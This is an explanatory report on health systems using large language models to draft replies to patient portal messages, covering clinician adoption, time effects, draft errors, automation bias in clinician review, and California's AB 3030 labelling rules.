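# Telling patients that AI drafted a clinical message: effects on trust, understanding and safety

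## How AI-drafted replies reach patients

A patient portal is a secure website or app through which patients read their medical records and exchange messages with their care team. Since 2023, some health systems, most of them in the United States, have connected large language models (AI systems that generate text) to their portals. When a patient sends a question, the model writes a reply, called an AI draft here, and a clinician decides whether to send, change or discard it.

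The patient sees only the finished message. A label is a statement to the patient that AI wrote or helped write it. A health system can pair the label with a human fallback, which is a stated, working way for the patient to reach a person about the message. Either may change how much patients trust the message, how well they understand it, and how likely anyone is to notice a mistake in it, but a change in one of these need not come with a change in the others. The accurate wording for a label depends on how the message was produced.

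### Portal messages and the clinician's inbox

Nearly 90 per cent of US health systems have a patient portal, according to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025). Patients write to ask questions between visits, request refills and follow up on test results. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which covers 366 studies, reports that messaging has become the most used portal function. The messages arrive in an inbox inside the electronic health record, the software that holds a clinic's patient files. Epic, the record system used in most of the live AI pilots, calls this inbox the In Basket.

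Patient-written messages rose 153 per cent between 2020 and 2025, according to a study in the medical journal JAMA that Olsen (2026) reported in *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds*. Office visits also rose over those years, so messages do not seem to be replacing appointments. Hu and colleagues cite a rise of 157 per cent, but they compare the COVID-19 pandemic with the period before it. Guo and colleagues found that total volume keeps rising while the number of messages per patient has levelled off, so some of the growth comes from new users.

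More than 150 In Basket messages a day is not uncommon for a physician, according to Paul Testa, the chief medical information officer at NYU Langone, a New York health system. Guo and colleagues cite a study of over 1,700 physicians in which messages asking for medical advice were associated with significantly more after-hours work, more so for specialists than for primary care physicians. US health authorities have introduced billing codes for some portal messages, but only where the reply involves a medical decision and takes more than five minutes of clinician time within seven days. Many short replies are therefore unpaid, so a tool that could reduce the time they take is appealing.

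### From the patient's question to the reply

UW Health, a health system in Wisconsin, switched on Epic's connection to OpenAI's model GPT-4, and *Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers* sets out how it works there:

1. The patient writes a message in MyChart, Epic's portal.
2. The software sorts the message into one of four classes that Epic fixed in advance: general questions, test results, medication, and paperwork such as employer forms.
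3. Each class has its own prompt, the block of text that goes to the model. The prompt holds the patient's message, items from the record such as name, age, allergies and medicines, and the most recent clinical note.
4. GPT-4 generates a draft, and the inbox shows it alongside the patient's message.
5. The clinician either starts from the draft or composes a new reply, and sends the result.

The quality of a draft depends heavily on what the prompt includes. The model is given one recent note and a selection of data, so a relevant fact in an older note is missing unless the patient mentions it. Guo and colleagues report better drafts when the prompt included the latest "assessment and plan", the part of a clinical note that gives the diagnosis and next steps.

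Details differ between sites. According to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, clinicians at NYU Langone could start with the draft, start from scratch, or use the ordinary reply function as before. The person choosing is often not a doctor. An early pilot by English and colleagues, included in Hu and colleagues' review, gave drafts to 93 physicians and advanced practice providers (such as nurse practitioners), 12 nurses and 14 medical assistants. A label stating that "your doctor" had checked the message would have been untrue for some of those replies.

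### Who wrote it and who checked it

A label has to tell apart three arrangements.

A **human-written** message contains no AI text. This covers clinics without the tool, but it also covers every reply for which the model produced a draft and the clinician ignored it. (A clinician who reads a draft and then starts afresh may still borrow an idea from it. No software log will show that.)

An **AI-drafted and reviewed** message is one that AI drafted and a licensed clinician read before it was sent. The clinician may have rewritten nearly all of it or sent it unchanged. "Reviewed" means only that the clinician read the draft, not that they caught any errors in it. A draft checked only by a medical assistant does not meet the definition, because medical assistants usually do not hold a clinical licence.

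An **AI-written and unreviewed** message is one that no clinician reads before it reaches the patient. The live pilots described here did not send messages this way, so their evidence transfers poorly to unreviewed messages, where the patient is the first human reader and the only one who can catch a mistake before acting on it. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a narrative review, supports only a supervised trial in which a clinician reviews and edits every draft before release, which excludes unreviewed treatment advice.

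Patients cannot reliably tell on their own whether AI drafted a message. In a pilot by Yan and colleagues, which Hu and colleagues summarise, patient advisers could not tell AI from human authorship for 76 per cent of messages.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is the patient's belief that the message or its sender is dependable, and researchers usually measure it with a rating. Reliance is whether the patient follows, questions or ignores the message. For example, someone who believes a weather forecast trusts it, and someone who leaves the umbrella at home because of it relies on it. Reliance is calibrated if this person leaves the umbrella behind when a forecast of a dry day is right and takes it when the forecast is wrong, perhaps after noticing black clouds. A general warning about forecasts might instead make the person carry an umbrella every day. That person trusts forecasts less and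 stays dry when one wrongly predicts a dry day, but is no better at telling a good forecast from a bad one. A label on a portal message could similarly lead a patient to doubt every labelled reply and question correct doses as often as wrong ones.

### How often clinicians use the drafts

In the early pilots, clinicians did not use most of the AI drafts. The table compares these pilots with two later studies. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reconstructed user behaviour at a New York health system from audit logs, which record who clicked what in the record system. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* comes from a hospital that does not work in English.

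| Study | Design | Who had the drafts | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, in Hu and colleagues | Prospective quality improvement study | 119 staff, including nurses and medical assistants | 12% |
| Afshar, in Hu and colleagues | Before-and-after comparison | 27 physicians | 17.5% |
| Afshar, follow-up | Same project, later | The 27 physicians plus 17 nurses | 35.8% |
| Garcia, in Hu and colleagues | Prospective quality improvement study | 162 clinicians | 20% |
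| *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* | Retrospective audit logs, October 2023 to August 2024 | 75 healthcare professionals | 19.4% |
| *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* | Prospective observational study | Hospital clinicians | 58% |

The settings and the staff differ too much for the table to be read as a rising trend. In Afshar's project, the share doubled after nurses joined. Rewriting the prompts had earlier reduced the number of "thumbs down" ratings but left use unchanged, which suggests the mix of staff mattered more than the prompts. In the New York logs, however, use rose from 12 to 20 per cent as the team refined its prompts, particularly among physicians. Physicians there favoured shorter drafts, while support staff preferred more empathetic ones.

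In May 2026, Guo and colleagues described the live pilots as showing low adoption and a near-universal need for edits. But their search ended in September 2025, and the early pilots used GPT-4, which is much weaker than newer models. A health system planning a label should measure its own adoption and editing rates rather than rely on rates from 2023.

In New York the model drafted a reply to every incoming message, but only a fifth of messages got any answer, so the 19.4 per cent makes sense only as a share of replies. For every hundred incoming messages, the model generated a hundred drafts and clinicians sent about twenty replies, about four of which began with AI text. NYU Tandon puts the total at more than 55,000 patient messages, so tens of thousands of drafts went unused.

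A draft counted as "used" may have been heavily edited before it was sent. At the non-English-language hospital, clinicians chose the draft as a starting point in 58 per cent of cases, but some then deleted more than nine-tenths of it. Among the physicians who kept more than a tenth (43 per cent), about 86 per cent of the draft's words appeared in the message that the patient received. Afshar's physicians were far less accepting, and sent only 2.6 per cent of drafts with minimal or no editing. Examples from a pilot by Tai-Seale and colleagues, also included in Hu and colleagues' review, showed physicians keeping the pleasantries and changing the substance. Such a reply counts as a used draft even though its medical content is largely the physician's own.

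All this counts against putting an AI label on every portal reply once a health system has switched the tool on. At the New York rate, about four in five labelled replies would contain no AI text. At Afshar's follow-up rate, nearly two in three would contain none, and at 58 per cent about two in five, not counting replies where the clinician opened the draft and then deleted it. The label "AI helped to write this message" would be false on a reply that a nurse typed from scratch. The vaguer "AI may have helped" would be true, but patients couldn't tell from it which replies to read more warily.

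Labeling only the replies that clinicians start from an AI draft looks feasible, because the record system already logs that click. This log is why the New York researchers could count drafts. The label would still appear on some messages in which only the greeting came from the model.

### Whether drafts speed up replies

Studies of speed measure handling time or turnaround time. Handling time is the time a clinician spends reading a message and writing the answer. Turnaround time is the time from the patient's message to the reply, most of which can be waiting.

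Early pilots did not find that drafts saved clinicians time. Garcia's pilot found no change in reading, writing or total reply time, although clinicians' ratings of task load and exhaustion fell significantly. Tai-Seale's pilot, which had the strongest design of the group, covered 10,679 replies and randomised physicians on a modified waiting list, with 25 getting the drafts at once, 27 getting them later, and 70 others serving as a contemporary control. Physicians with access to drafts spent significantly longer reading, took no less time to reply, and sent significantly longer messages. They could have spent the extra reading time checking the drafts carefully, or simply getting through a second text. The pattern was similar at the non-English-language hospital, where clinicians who kept the draft wrote faster but took longer to start, and total inbox time stayed about the same.

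Some of the time physicians spend on AI drafts goes to editing. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes how Sarah Preum and Parker Seegmiller, computer scientists at the college, compared AI replies with a dataset of real responses that they developed with healthcare professionals. They concluded that physicians may spend more time fixing a draft than writing the reply themselves. Xi's *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (2026) summarises a study by Poursoltan and colleagues, who found that edits involving clinical interpretation took the most time per message, but scheduling edits took the most time overall because they were so frequent.

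In New York, turnaround time was 6.76 per cent shorter with AI drafts, despite slightly more steps in the inbox. According to TechTarget, the researchers cautioned that the work of reviewing the drafts might offset this gain.

The largest study, from Columbia University Irving Medical Center, appeared in JAMA Network Open in autumn 2026. The researchers analysed 983,154 first responses by 1,542 clinicians to 272,091 patients between March 2023 and May 2025. Epic's draft tool arrived in December 2024. According to Yesil (2026), in *AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time*, adoption across the centre was associated with an 8.6 per cent increase in overall turnaround time, while turnaround was 29.5 per cent shorter for replies that clinicians built on a draft. Overton (2026), in *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times*, also describes both effects, but leads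 with the faster replies where Yesil leads with the overall increase, so the two summaries can seem to contradict each other.

A made-up example shows how both can be true. Suppose the average reply took 10 hours before the rollout and 10.86 hours after it, and that clinicians used drafts for one reply in five. If those replies were 29.5 per cent quicker than the rest, they took about 8.1 hours and the others about 11.5. The average rose because replies written without drafts, which were the majority, took longer than before.

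Replies may have slowed because clinicians spent time reading drafts they then rejected, or because the inbox grew busier after December 2024 for unrelated reasons. The 29.5 per cent figure is also hard to interpret, since clinicians choose when to use a draft and probably do so for easy questions, which they would have answered quickly anyway. Observational data from a single centre cannot settle either point. The 8.6 per cent figure is more relevant to someone deciding whether to buy the tool, because a health system that switches drafts on cannot ensure that every draft is worth using.

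With the tool, the overall share of replies that clinicians sent after hours barely changed (0.61 percentage points, not statistically significant), but the timing shifted for some messages. For daytime questions about test results, using a draft was associated with an after-hours share 3.67 points lower. For messages that arrived outside working hours, it was associated with a share 4.52 points higher, which Yesil interprets as doctors finding it easier to answer from home. These results changed with the definition of working hours, so they are weaker than the turnaround figures. If the pattern holds, more evening drafts will get their only human check from a clinician who is officially off duty.

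## What clinician review of a draft catches and misses

With the words "reviewed by your doctor", a health system tells the patient that a doctor read the message before it went out. Many patients will take this to mean that the doctor checked the facts and removed anything dangerous. Understood that way, the phrase is a safety claim, and it is true only if clinicians reliably catch the errors in drafts. (It can also carry legal weight, since California exempts reviewed messages from its labelling rule.)

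How many errors reach patients depends on how many drafts contain one, how often clinicians discard those drafts, and how often they fix the rest. Suppose a model generates 1,000 drafts and 50 contain a serious error. If clinicians discard 30 of the 50 and correct 15 of the remaining 20, five patients receive a message with a serious error. The health system can count discarded drafts and edits in its logs, but it can't count those five because a draft with a missed error looks the same in the logs as a sound one.

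### Four kinds of error

A clinician who knows the subject can catch some errors just by reading the draft. Lee, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Use of a Medical Communication Framework*, give an obvious example, in which a patient asked about donating a kidney and the draft explained how to donate blood.

Missed urgency is harder to notice because every sentence in the draft can be true. For example, a patient on chemotherapy might write that she has a fever, and the draft might recommend rest and plenty of fluids. That is ordinary advice for a fever, but a fever during chemotherapy can be the first sign of a life-threatening infection, so she needs care the same day.

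A draft is missing context when it answers without a fact that would change the answer. In an example from Dartmouth, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI draft suggested adjusting her diet, but a physician asked whether she might be pregnant. Nothing in the draft looks wrong, so the reviewer has to notice that it doesn't ask about pregnancy.

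Reviewers can miss outdated advice because it was once correct. In 2024, the US Preventive Services Task Force lowered its recommended starting age for routine mammograms from 50 to 40. A model trained on older text might draft a message telling a 43-year-old that she can wait, and a reviewer would catch this only if they knew about the change.

Missing content may be more common than false content. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study by Asgari and colleagues, in which clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences from experiments with AI-written clinical notes. They found invented statements at a rate of 1.47 per cent and omissions at a rate of 3.45 per cent, and judged 44 per cent of the inventions serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. The rates won't carry over exactly to portal replies, which answer a question rather than summarise a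 consultation, but a reviewer who checks only what the draft says would miss omissions in either.

### How often drafts contain errors

The best-known figure comes from a 2024 study by Shan Chen and colleagues. GPT-4 drafted replies to 100 invented messages from cancer patients, using simulated medical records, and six radiation oncologists assessed the drafts. About 7 per cent posed a risk of severe harm or death, according to Hu and colleagues. Lee and colleagues attribute the potential for harm to drafts that misjudged the urgency of the situation or failed to convey it. The 7 per cent figure describes unedited drafts from a model that is now several generations old, in a specialty where mistakes are unusually dangerous, so it does not measure how often portal messages harm patients.

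Lee and colleagues, at Ohio State University, examined 201 drafts written for real patient messages in a primary care pilot that ran from September 2023 to April 2024. Two physicians scored each draft on five parts of good communication. About 73 per cent had at least one weakness, though this could be as mild as an out-of-place pleasantry. The physicians faulted the information itself in 89 drafts (44 per cent). Of these, 58 did not address what the patient wanted to know (29 per cent of all drafts), 32 made wrong assumptions about how the clinic works (16 per cent), and 21 contained plainly wrong information (10 per cent). A draft could have several faults, and a fault counted if either physician marked it.

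These rates might be too high for a clinic today. The pilot used GPT-3.5, which is even older than GPT-4, and the team chose messages for variety and complexity rather than at random. But the reviewers saw the patient's message and the draft, not the chart, and assumed that whatever the model took from the record was right, so they could not have noticed if a draft contradicted the patient's last clinic note.

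A Stanford team did give its reviewer the record. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025; not the Chen of the oncology study) used drafts from October 2024 to January 2025. A language model and a physician first sorted the errors in 1,000 drafts into 59 types. A physician then reviewed 100 other drafts and found at least one error in 57, nearly always in clinical reasoning. This overstates the usual rate, because the team deliberately filled about half of the sample with drafts that error-checking software had flagged, and the software flagged only about a fifth of drafts in the wider set. The rate also depends on one physician's judgement.

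Newer models probably make fewer false statements, but they are less likely to solve the problem of missing context, because a model can't use a fact that the health system leaves out of the prompt. At Ohio State the model had no access to clinic notes, partly for privacy reasons and partly because the hospital paid for any extra text it sent.

### What clinicians change

Edits are the most direct record of clinician review, but not every edit corrects an error. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Dartmouth's news account, measured how much a clinician would have to change in an AI draft. Its 146,000 conversations date from 2020 to 2024 and pair patients' messages with replies that clinicians wrote themselves. The researchers trained models on nearly all of them and tested the models on three sets of 300, 100 and 300 messages.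 They could not try the drafts on live messages, so the study does not give an error rate for AI replies that patients received.

Their software compares a draft with a clinician's own reply to the same message, sentence by sentence. Content found only in the draft counts as a deletion, and content found only in the clinician's reply counts as an addition. Precision is the share of the draft that the clinician could keep. Recall is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already covers. The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low.

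Clinicians could keep about a fifth of a draft from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best commercial model, and the draft covered about two-fifths of the clinician's reply. The model scored 0.26, which the researchers interpret as a 26 per cent reduction in editing. But when they used one clinician's reply as the draft for another clinician, the score was only 0.24. Competent clinicians answer the same message very differently, so a heavily edited draft may still have been safe.

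Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36 per cent of their replies, but three small models with minimal instructions did so in only 2 per cent of their drafts. Medical assessments, such as explanations of a test result, appeared in 34 per cent of clinicians' replies and 89 per cent of those drafts, so the models were giving answers where clinicians would have asked questions. When the researchers described the elements of a good reply in the prompt, the share of drafts with symptom questions rose to 26 per cent, which suggests the problem is partly fixable. Until a health system fixes it, a reviewer who only checks whether the draft's statements are true will let many premature answers through.

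In the study Xi summarised, scheduling edits took the most time overall. These edits probably fix mistakes that are easy to catch, since staff know their own clinic's rules. Such mistakes may still do harm indirectly if correcting them leaves the reviewer too little attention for the medical content. Time spent on edits reflects only the problems that physicians noticed.

Whether a patient with a medical question gets an AI-drafted answer or one written from scratch may also depend on who reviews the draft. The two Ohio State reviewers would have used at least part of 57 per cent of the drafts for general messages, on average, but they often disagreed about which ones. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.26 for general messages and 0.81 for clerical messages, such as requests for forms.

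Working from a draft can change the clinician's own answer too. Hu and colleagues report that physicians' replies in the oncology study became more consistent when they had AI assistance. The drafts may have reminded physicians of things they would have forgotten, or the physicians may have been adopting the model's view of the case, which would mean they were no longer an independent check on it.

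### Automation bias and falling vigilance

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who drew on aviation, medicine and the military. They attributed the bias to how people divide their limited attention, giving less to work that a machine seems to be doing well.

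Careful checking makes a difference only when a draft is wrong. A nurse who has read forty sound drafts in a row will reasonably expect that the next one is probably sound too, and will be tempted to skim it. Better drafts could therefore make clinicians more likely to miss each remaining error. Suppose 10 drafts in 100 contain an error and clinicians catch 80 per cent of these errors, so that two reach patients. If a new model cuts the errors to 2 in 100 but clinicians now catch only 40 per cent, an average of 1.2 reach patients. Patients are safer, but review now catches only 0.8 errors per 100 drafts, down from 8.

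Clinicians say they don't fully check AI drafts. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital, 56 of whom used tools such as ChatGPT at least weekly for clinical documents. On average, these users said they checked 70 per cent of the output line by line. Nearly two-thirds had come across an error that could have affected a patient. Those who trusted the tools more tended to check less (correlation −0.31). People may overstate how carefully they check, and most of the documents were letters and discharge summaries, which differ from quick portal replies. The survey also doesn't show whether trust reduced checking or whether people came to trust the tools after checking and finding few errors.

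To measure how often clinicians miss AI errors, researchers need cases where they know the AI was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a mammogram experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues planted errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested physicians on written questions. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) and *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) report experiments in pathology, where specialists examine tissue.

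| Experiment | Task | Result when the AI was wrong | Resemblance to inbox work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch, in *Augmentation or erosion?* | 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with supposed AI advice | Correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% for the least experienced and 46% for the most experienced | Weak: images, and 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong |
| Chanda and colleagues | 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 exam-style questions each, before and after seeing an AI answer | Physicians gave up a correct answer in 17 of 48 cases | Closest: written advice on diagnosis and treatment, but no patient and no inbox |
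| *Stuck on Suggestions* | Experts made 560 AI-supported estimates of the share of tumour cells in tissue | A correct judgement became wrong in 38 of the 560 | Weak: images, though some of the work was under time pressure |
| *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* | Pathologists read lung tissue in a randomised crossover trial | 12 harmful adoptions, with the AI wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings | Weak: images, but errors were rare, as they would be with good drafts |

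Percentages calculated from this table are not comparable because they have different denominators. The 38 cases in *Stuck on Suggestions* are 7 per cent of all assessments, including those where the AI was right. Chanda's 17 cases are 35 per cent of those where the physician had been right and the AI was wrong. This much narrower group matters most for judging review, because it shows what happens when the clinician could have stopped the error.

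The radiologists in Dratsch's study saw only correct advice for the first ten mammograms, which was meant to build their trust. Their accuracy later fell sharply, which fits the idea that a run of correct advice lowers vigilance. But all the radiologists went through the same sequence, so the experiment can't separate the effect of that run from the effect of the wrong advice.

The lung trial counts against a simple version of the vigilance argument. The AI was right about 98 per cent of the time, which should have encouraged complacency, yet harmful adoptions amounted to only a tenth of its errors. But a pathologist can compare the AI's answer with the tissue straight away, whereas a clinician checking a reply about medication may have to open another part of the record. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to AI more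 as its output gets harder to verify. If that holds for portal messages, clinicians will be worst at catching errors that can only be found by checking the chart.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not make experts give up correct judgements more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. This finding comes from descriptive figures from a reduced sample. Time pressure might have a similar effect on clinicians answering messages at the end of a clinic day.

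Chanda's experiment is the most informative for portal messages, because physicians had to judge fluent medical text. With the AI's help, their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, and only one of the 46 did worse. But the physicians wrote down their own answers before they saw the AI's. In Epic's inbox the draft appears next to the patient's message, so a clinician can read it before forming a view. Clinicians could therefore be more likely to accept a wrong draft than Chanda's figures suggest. However, a clinician who has known the patient for years may notice things that an exam question would not bring out.

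Some evidence from real care suggests that doctors keep thinking for themselves when they are given AI output. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, some specialists received a chatbot's assessment before seeing the patient. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish these specialists' notes from those of colleagues who had no chatbot, and it did about as well as guessing, which suggests that the specialists were not copying the assessments wholesale. This result does not measure how many of the chatbot's errors they caught. The specialists could also question the patient in person, which a clinician reviewing a draft in an inbox cannot do.

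A clinician working with a model also does not always do better than the model alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses, but physicians working with the AI did not clearly beat the AI by itself. A small study by Tailor and colleagues, included in Hu and colleagues' review, found the opposite for written replies. On 21 invented questions about the retina, the replies that eye specialists produced with GPT-4 scored higher for quality than those of either the specialists or the models alone. Review can clearly improve replies when a specialist handles a few questions in their own field, but a nurse or physician with a full inbox works in less favourable conditions.

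### Aids to review

An obvious remedy is to show clinicians where the AI's answer came from. Chanda's AI displayed sources with each answer, and the physicians rated whether each source supported it. The results cut both ways:

- When the AI was right and the physician had been wrong, the physician switched to the right answer in 77 per cent of cases if a source seemed to support it, and in 34 per cent if none did.
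- When the AI was wrong and the physician had been right, the physician held firm in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if one did.

So apparent support from a source persuaded physicians of both good and bad answers. The numbers in the second comparison are small, and the physicians' own ratings defined the groups. A wrong answer that was persuasive for other reasons may therefore have led them both to see support in the source and to change their minds. Still, a health system that adds citations to drafts should not assume that they make review safer until it has checked that the cited passages support the text.

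In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also describes, biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Showing clinicians visual explanations of the advice did not remove the harm.

Marking doubtful passages would direct the reviewer's attention to specific parts of a draft, and the Stanford software comes close to doing this. A second language model reads the patient's message, the draft and up to five similar past exchanges, then flags likely errors and gives a reason for each. The model performed better with the past exchanges than without them, but it still flagged only 36 of the 100 test drafts. The physician flagged 57, so the model missed at least 21 faulty drafts. It was also often wrong about the details, as the physician had identified only 59 of the 134 specific errors it reported.

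Such a tool would flag correct text in some drafts and miss errors in others. If clinicians come to treat unmarked text as safe, they may check it less than they would without the tool. Chen and colleagues measured how well the software finds errors, not whether clinicians catch more with its help. The past exchanges could also cause errors, because a reply written before a guideline changed could make outdated advice look normal.

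Another approach is to require the clinician to complete a step before sending the reply. In Chanda's experiment, a partial test of this approach, physicians first committed to an answer and then had to judge every source. They still gave up a correct answer in about a third of the cases where the AI was wrong. The experiment had no group without these steps, so there might have been more errors without them. But rating the sources drew attention to whether the evidence matched the AI's answer, and physicians could do this properly and still end up with the wrong answer.

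For portal messages, a better step would target the errors that are hardest to see in the text. The inbox could hide the draft until the clinician has read the patient's message and chosen "today", "this week" or "routine". This would take a few seconds, and the clinician would judge urgency, which was the problem in the dangerous oncology drafts, without being influenced by the draft. This suggestion is an extrapolation from the experiments, and the benefit could fade if clinicians start to click "routine" by habit. A tick box labelled "I have reviewed this message" seems much weaker, because a clinician can tick it without thinking.

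Health systems could also change what the AI produces. Seegmiller and colleagues suggest that, where clinicians tend to disagree, the AI should offer content to consider instead of finished sentences. For the woman with nausea, the inbox might show "ask about other symptoms or pregnancy?" and leave the reply to the physician. Lee and colleagues suggest using AI to proofread replies that clinicians have written. Clinicians would then think about the case before seeing any AI text, and an AI error would appear as a proposed change to their own words, which they may be quicker to question. The drawback is that clinicians would have to write the reply first. But the Ohio State physicians who stayed to the end of the pilot voted unanimously against adopting the drafting tool, because they felt that reading and editing its drafts took more mental effort than it saved.

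## Which messages need a label, and what the label should say

California requires clinics to label AI-generated messages about a patient's health unless a licensed clinician reads them first. In the live pilots described so far, staff read every draft before sending it, and most of those staff were clinicians, so the law would have required a label on very few of the replies. Health systems that label reviewed messages mostly do so by choice and decide the wording themselves.

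### California's AB 3030

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 3030 in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2025, according to *State Member Board Briefs* (2025). AGORA's *California AB 3030 (AI Health Care Services)* reproduces the bill's short text.

It covers health facilities, which admit people for 24 hours or longer; clinics, which treat outpatients; solo physicians' offices; and group practices. It does not cover insurers or companies that sell health chatbots directly to the public.

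The duty applies when one of these organisations uses generative AI to produce a written or spoken message about "patient clinical information", defined in the law as information about a patient's health status. Appointment scheduling, billing and other clerical matters do not count. The law sets no minimum for how much of a message AI must have produced, so it is unclear from the text alone whether a nurse's own reply with an AI-written greeting would need a label.

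A message that meets these conditions needs a statement that generative AI produced it. The position depends on the medium:

- In letters, emails and "other occasional messages", which would include most portal replies, the label goes prominently at the beginning.
- In a continuous online exchange, such as a chat, it stays prominently on display throughout.
- In audio, the patient hears it at the start and again at the end.
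- In video, it stays on display throughout.

The message also needs clear instructions for contacting a human. That person can be a health care provider, an employee of the organisation or some "other appropriate person", so a receptionist's phone number would probably do. The law sets no deadline for an answer and does not require the person to have seen the message. (Whether such instructions help patients is a separate matter, covered later.)

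Neither duty applies if a "human licensed or certified health care provider" has "read and reviewed" the message. The reviewer can be a nurse or a physician and need not know the patient. A medical assistant without a licence or certificate from one of the state's health professions boards does not qualify. The law does not define "reviewed" or require the reviewer to change the message, open the patient's record or document the check.

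The exemption was a late addition. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* of the June 2024 version of the bill lists it as a recent amendment. The same analysis describes a clause, absent from the final law, that would have required reviewed messages to carry a label stating that AI generated them and a human reviewed them.

Licensed facilities and clinics that break the law may face civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation and lose their permits, according to Wrigley's *California AB 3030*. Physicians answer to the state's medical boards.

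### Four messages under the law

If a man asks for a refill of his blood pressure tablets and the model replies that the pharmacy has his order, the message looks clerical and probably needs no label, even if nobody reads it before it is sent. If the model adds that his last reading was high and that he should now take two tablets a day, the message is about his health and needs both a label and contact instructions, unless a licensed clinician reads it first. The law does not mention refills, and even the name of a drug can reveal a diagnosis, so a cautious clinic would treat all refill messages as clinical.

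A woman asks what her potassium level means, and the model drafts an explanation, which is clearly clinical information. If her physician reads the draft and sends it, the law doesn't require a label or contact instructions. If only an unlicensed medical assistant reads it, the law requires both, although the text may be identical.

An AI model might write to tell a patient that she has an appointment at nine on Tuesday. Scheduling messages are exempt, so the clinic can send this one without a label even if no one has reviewed it. But if the model adds that she should stop her blood thinner five days beforehand, the message is no longer only about scheduling. A health system that sorts messages by topic before deciding which to label could easily miss that instruction.

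Suppose a father tells his clinic's chat tool at two in the morning that his toddler has a fever, and he gets an answer from the model within seconds. No clinician has read that answer, so the label and instructions for reaching a person must stay on the screen throughout the chat.

From 1 January 2027, a label may not be enough to make that chat lawful. AB 1979, which became law on 30 September 2026, bars the same four kinds of organisation from using AI to independently perform any clinical function that legally requires a professional licence (CalMatters, *AB 1979*, 2026). Deciding whether the toddler needs to be seen tonight looks like such a function. The law still allows communication that involves no professional judgement, such as a message that a patient's record has changed. Clinics will have to work out when general information about fevers becomes advice about this child.

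Another California law, *AB 489* (California Legislature, 2025), deals with the deceptive use of health-profession terms in AI. Its author wanted patients to be able to tell a member of their care team from a chatbot (Office of Assemblymember Mia Bonta, 2025). A chat tool that signed its answers "Nurse Amy" would risk violating the law, even with an AI label at the top of the screen.

### What the exemption rewards

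The exemption for reviewed messages gives health systems a reason to have a clinician read each draft. If reviewed and unreviewed messages needed the same label, a clinic could skip the review to save money without changing its labeling obligations. The exemption also fits the idea that clinicians who send a message adopt it as their own. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) of AB 1979 notes that physicians who use AI are still bound by the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably careful colleague would do.

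But a clinic can qualify for the exemption with very little reading. If a clinic sends 200 AI drafts a day and a nurse spends ten seconds on each, the work takes about 33 minutes. If she spends three minutes on each and opens the record when something looks odd, it takes ten hours. AB 3030 does not distinguish between the two, unless a regulator decides that ten seconds is not a review. A health system that expects patients to dislike the label therefore has a reason to choose the quickest review that will remove it. In the experiments on wrong AI advice, clinicians missed some errors even when they were trying to catch them, and they will presumably miss more if they spend only ten seconds on each draft.

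Once someone has reviewed the message, the duty to label it no longer applies, and neither does the duty to tell the patient how to reach a person. If a hurried reviewer misses an error, the patient may not have the instructions that might have helped them query it.

California's newer law does little to change this. According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026), an earlier version of AB 1979 required licensed professionals to exercise independent judgement when they approved an AI-based clinical decision. The amended version only requires employers to take reasonable steps to ensure that professionals retain the ability to exercise it. A nurse with 200 drafts to approve arguably has that ability, but if her employer allows her only ten seconds for each, its steps might not be reasonable.

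Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) reports that Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on the day AB 1979 became law. The bill would have stopped developers and deployers of AI from avoiding liability by arguing that the clinician should have overridden the output, according to Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026). Without the bill, they can still try that argument when a clinician misses an error in a draft.

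The clause that California dropped would have required a label on every AI message, so a quick glance could have changed the label's wording but not removed it. This would have weakened the incentive for token review without eliminating it, because the words "reviewed by a human" would have appeared whether the review took ten seconds or three minutes.

### Other laws that reach clinical messages

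Congress had not passed significant legislation on AI in healthcare by May 2026 (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026, *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare*), so US rules differ by state. Manatt Health counted 33 new health AI laws in 22 states by mid-2026. Many concern insurers, therapy or public chatbots, and barely affect ordinary portal replies.

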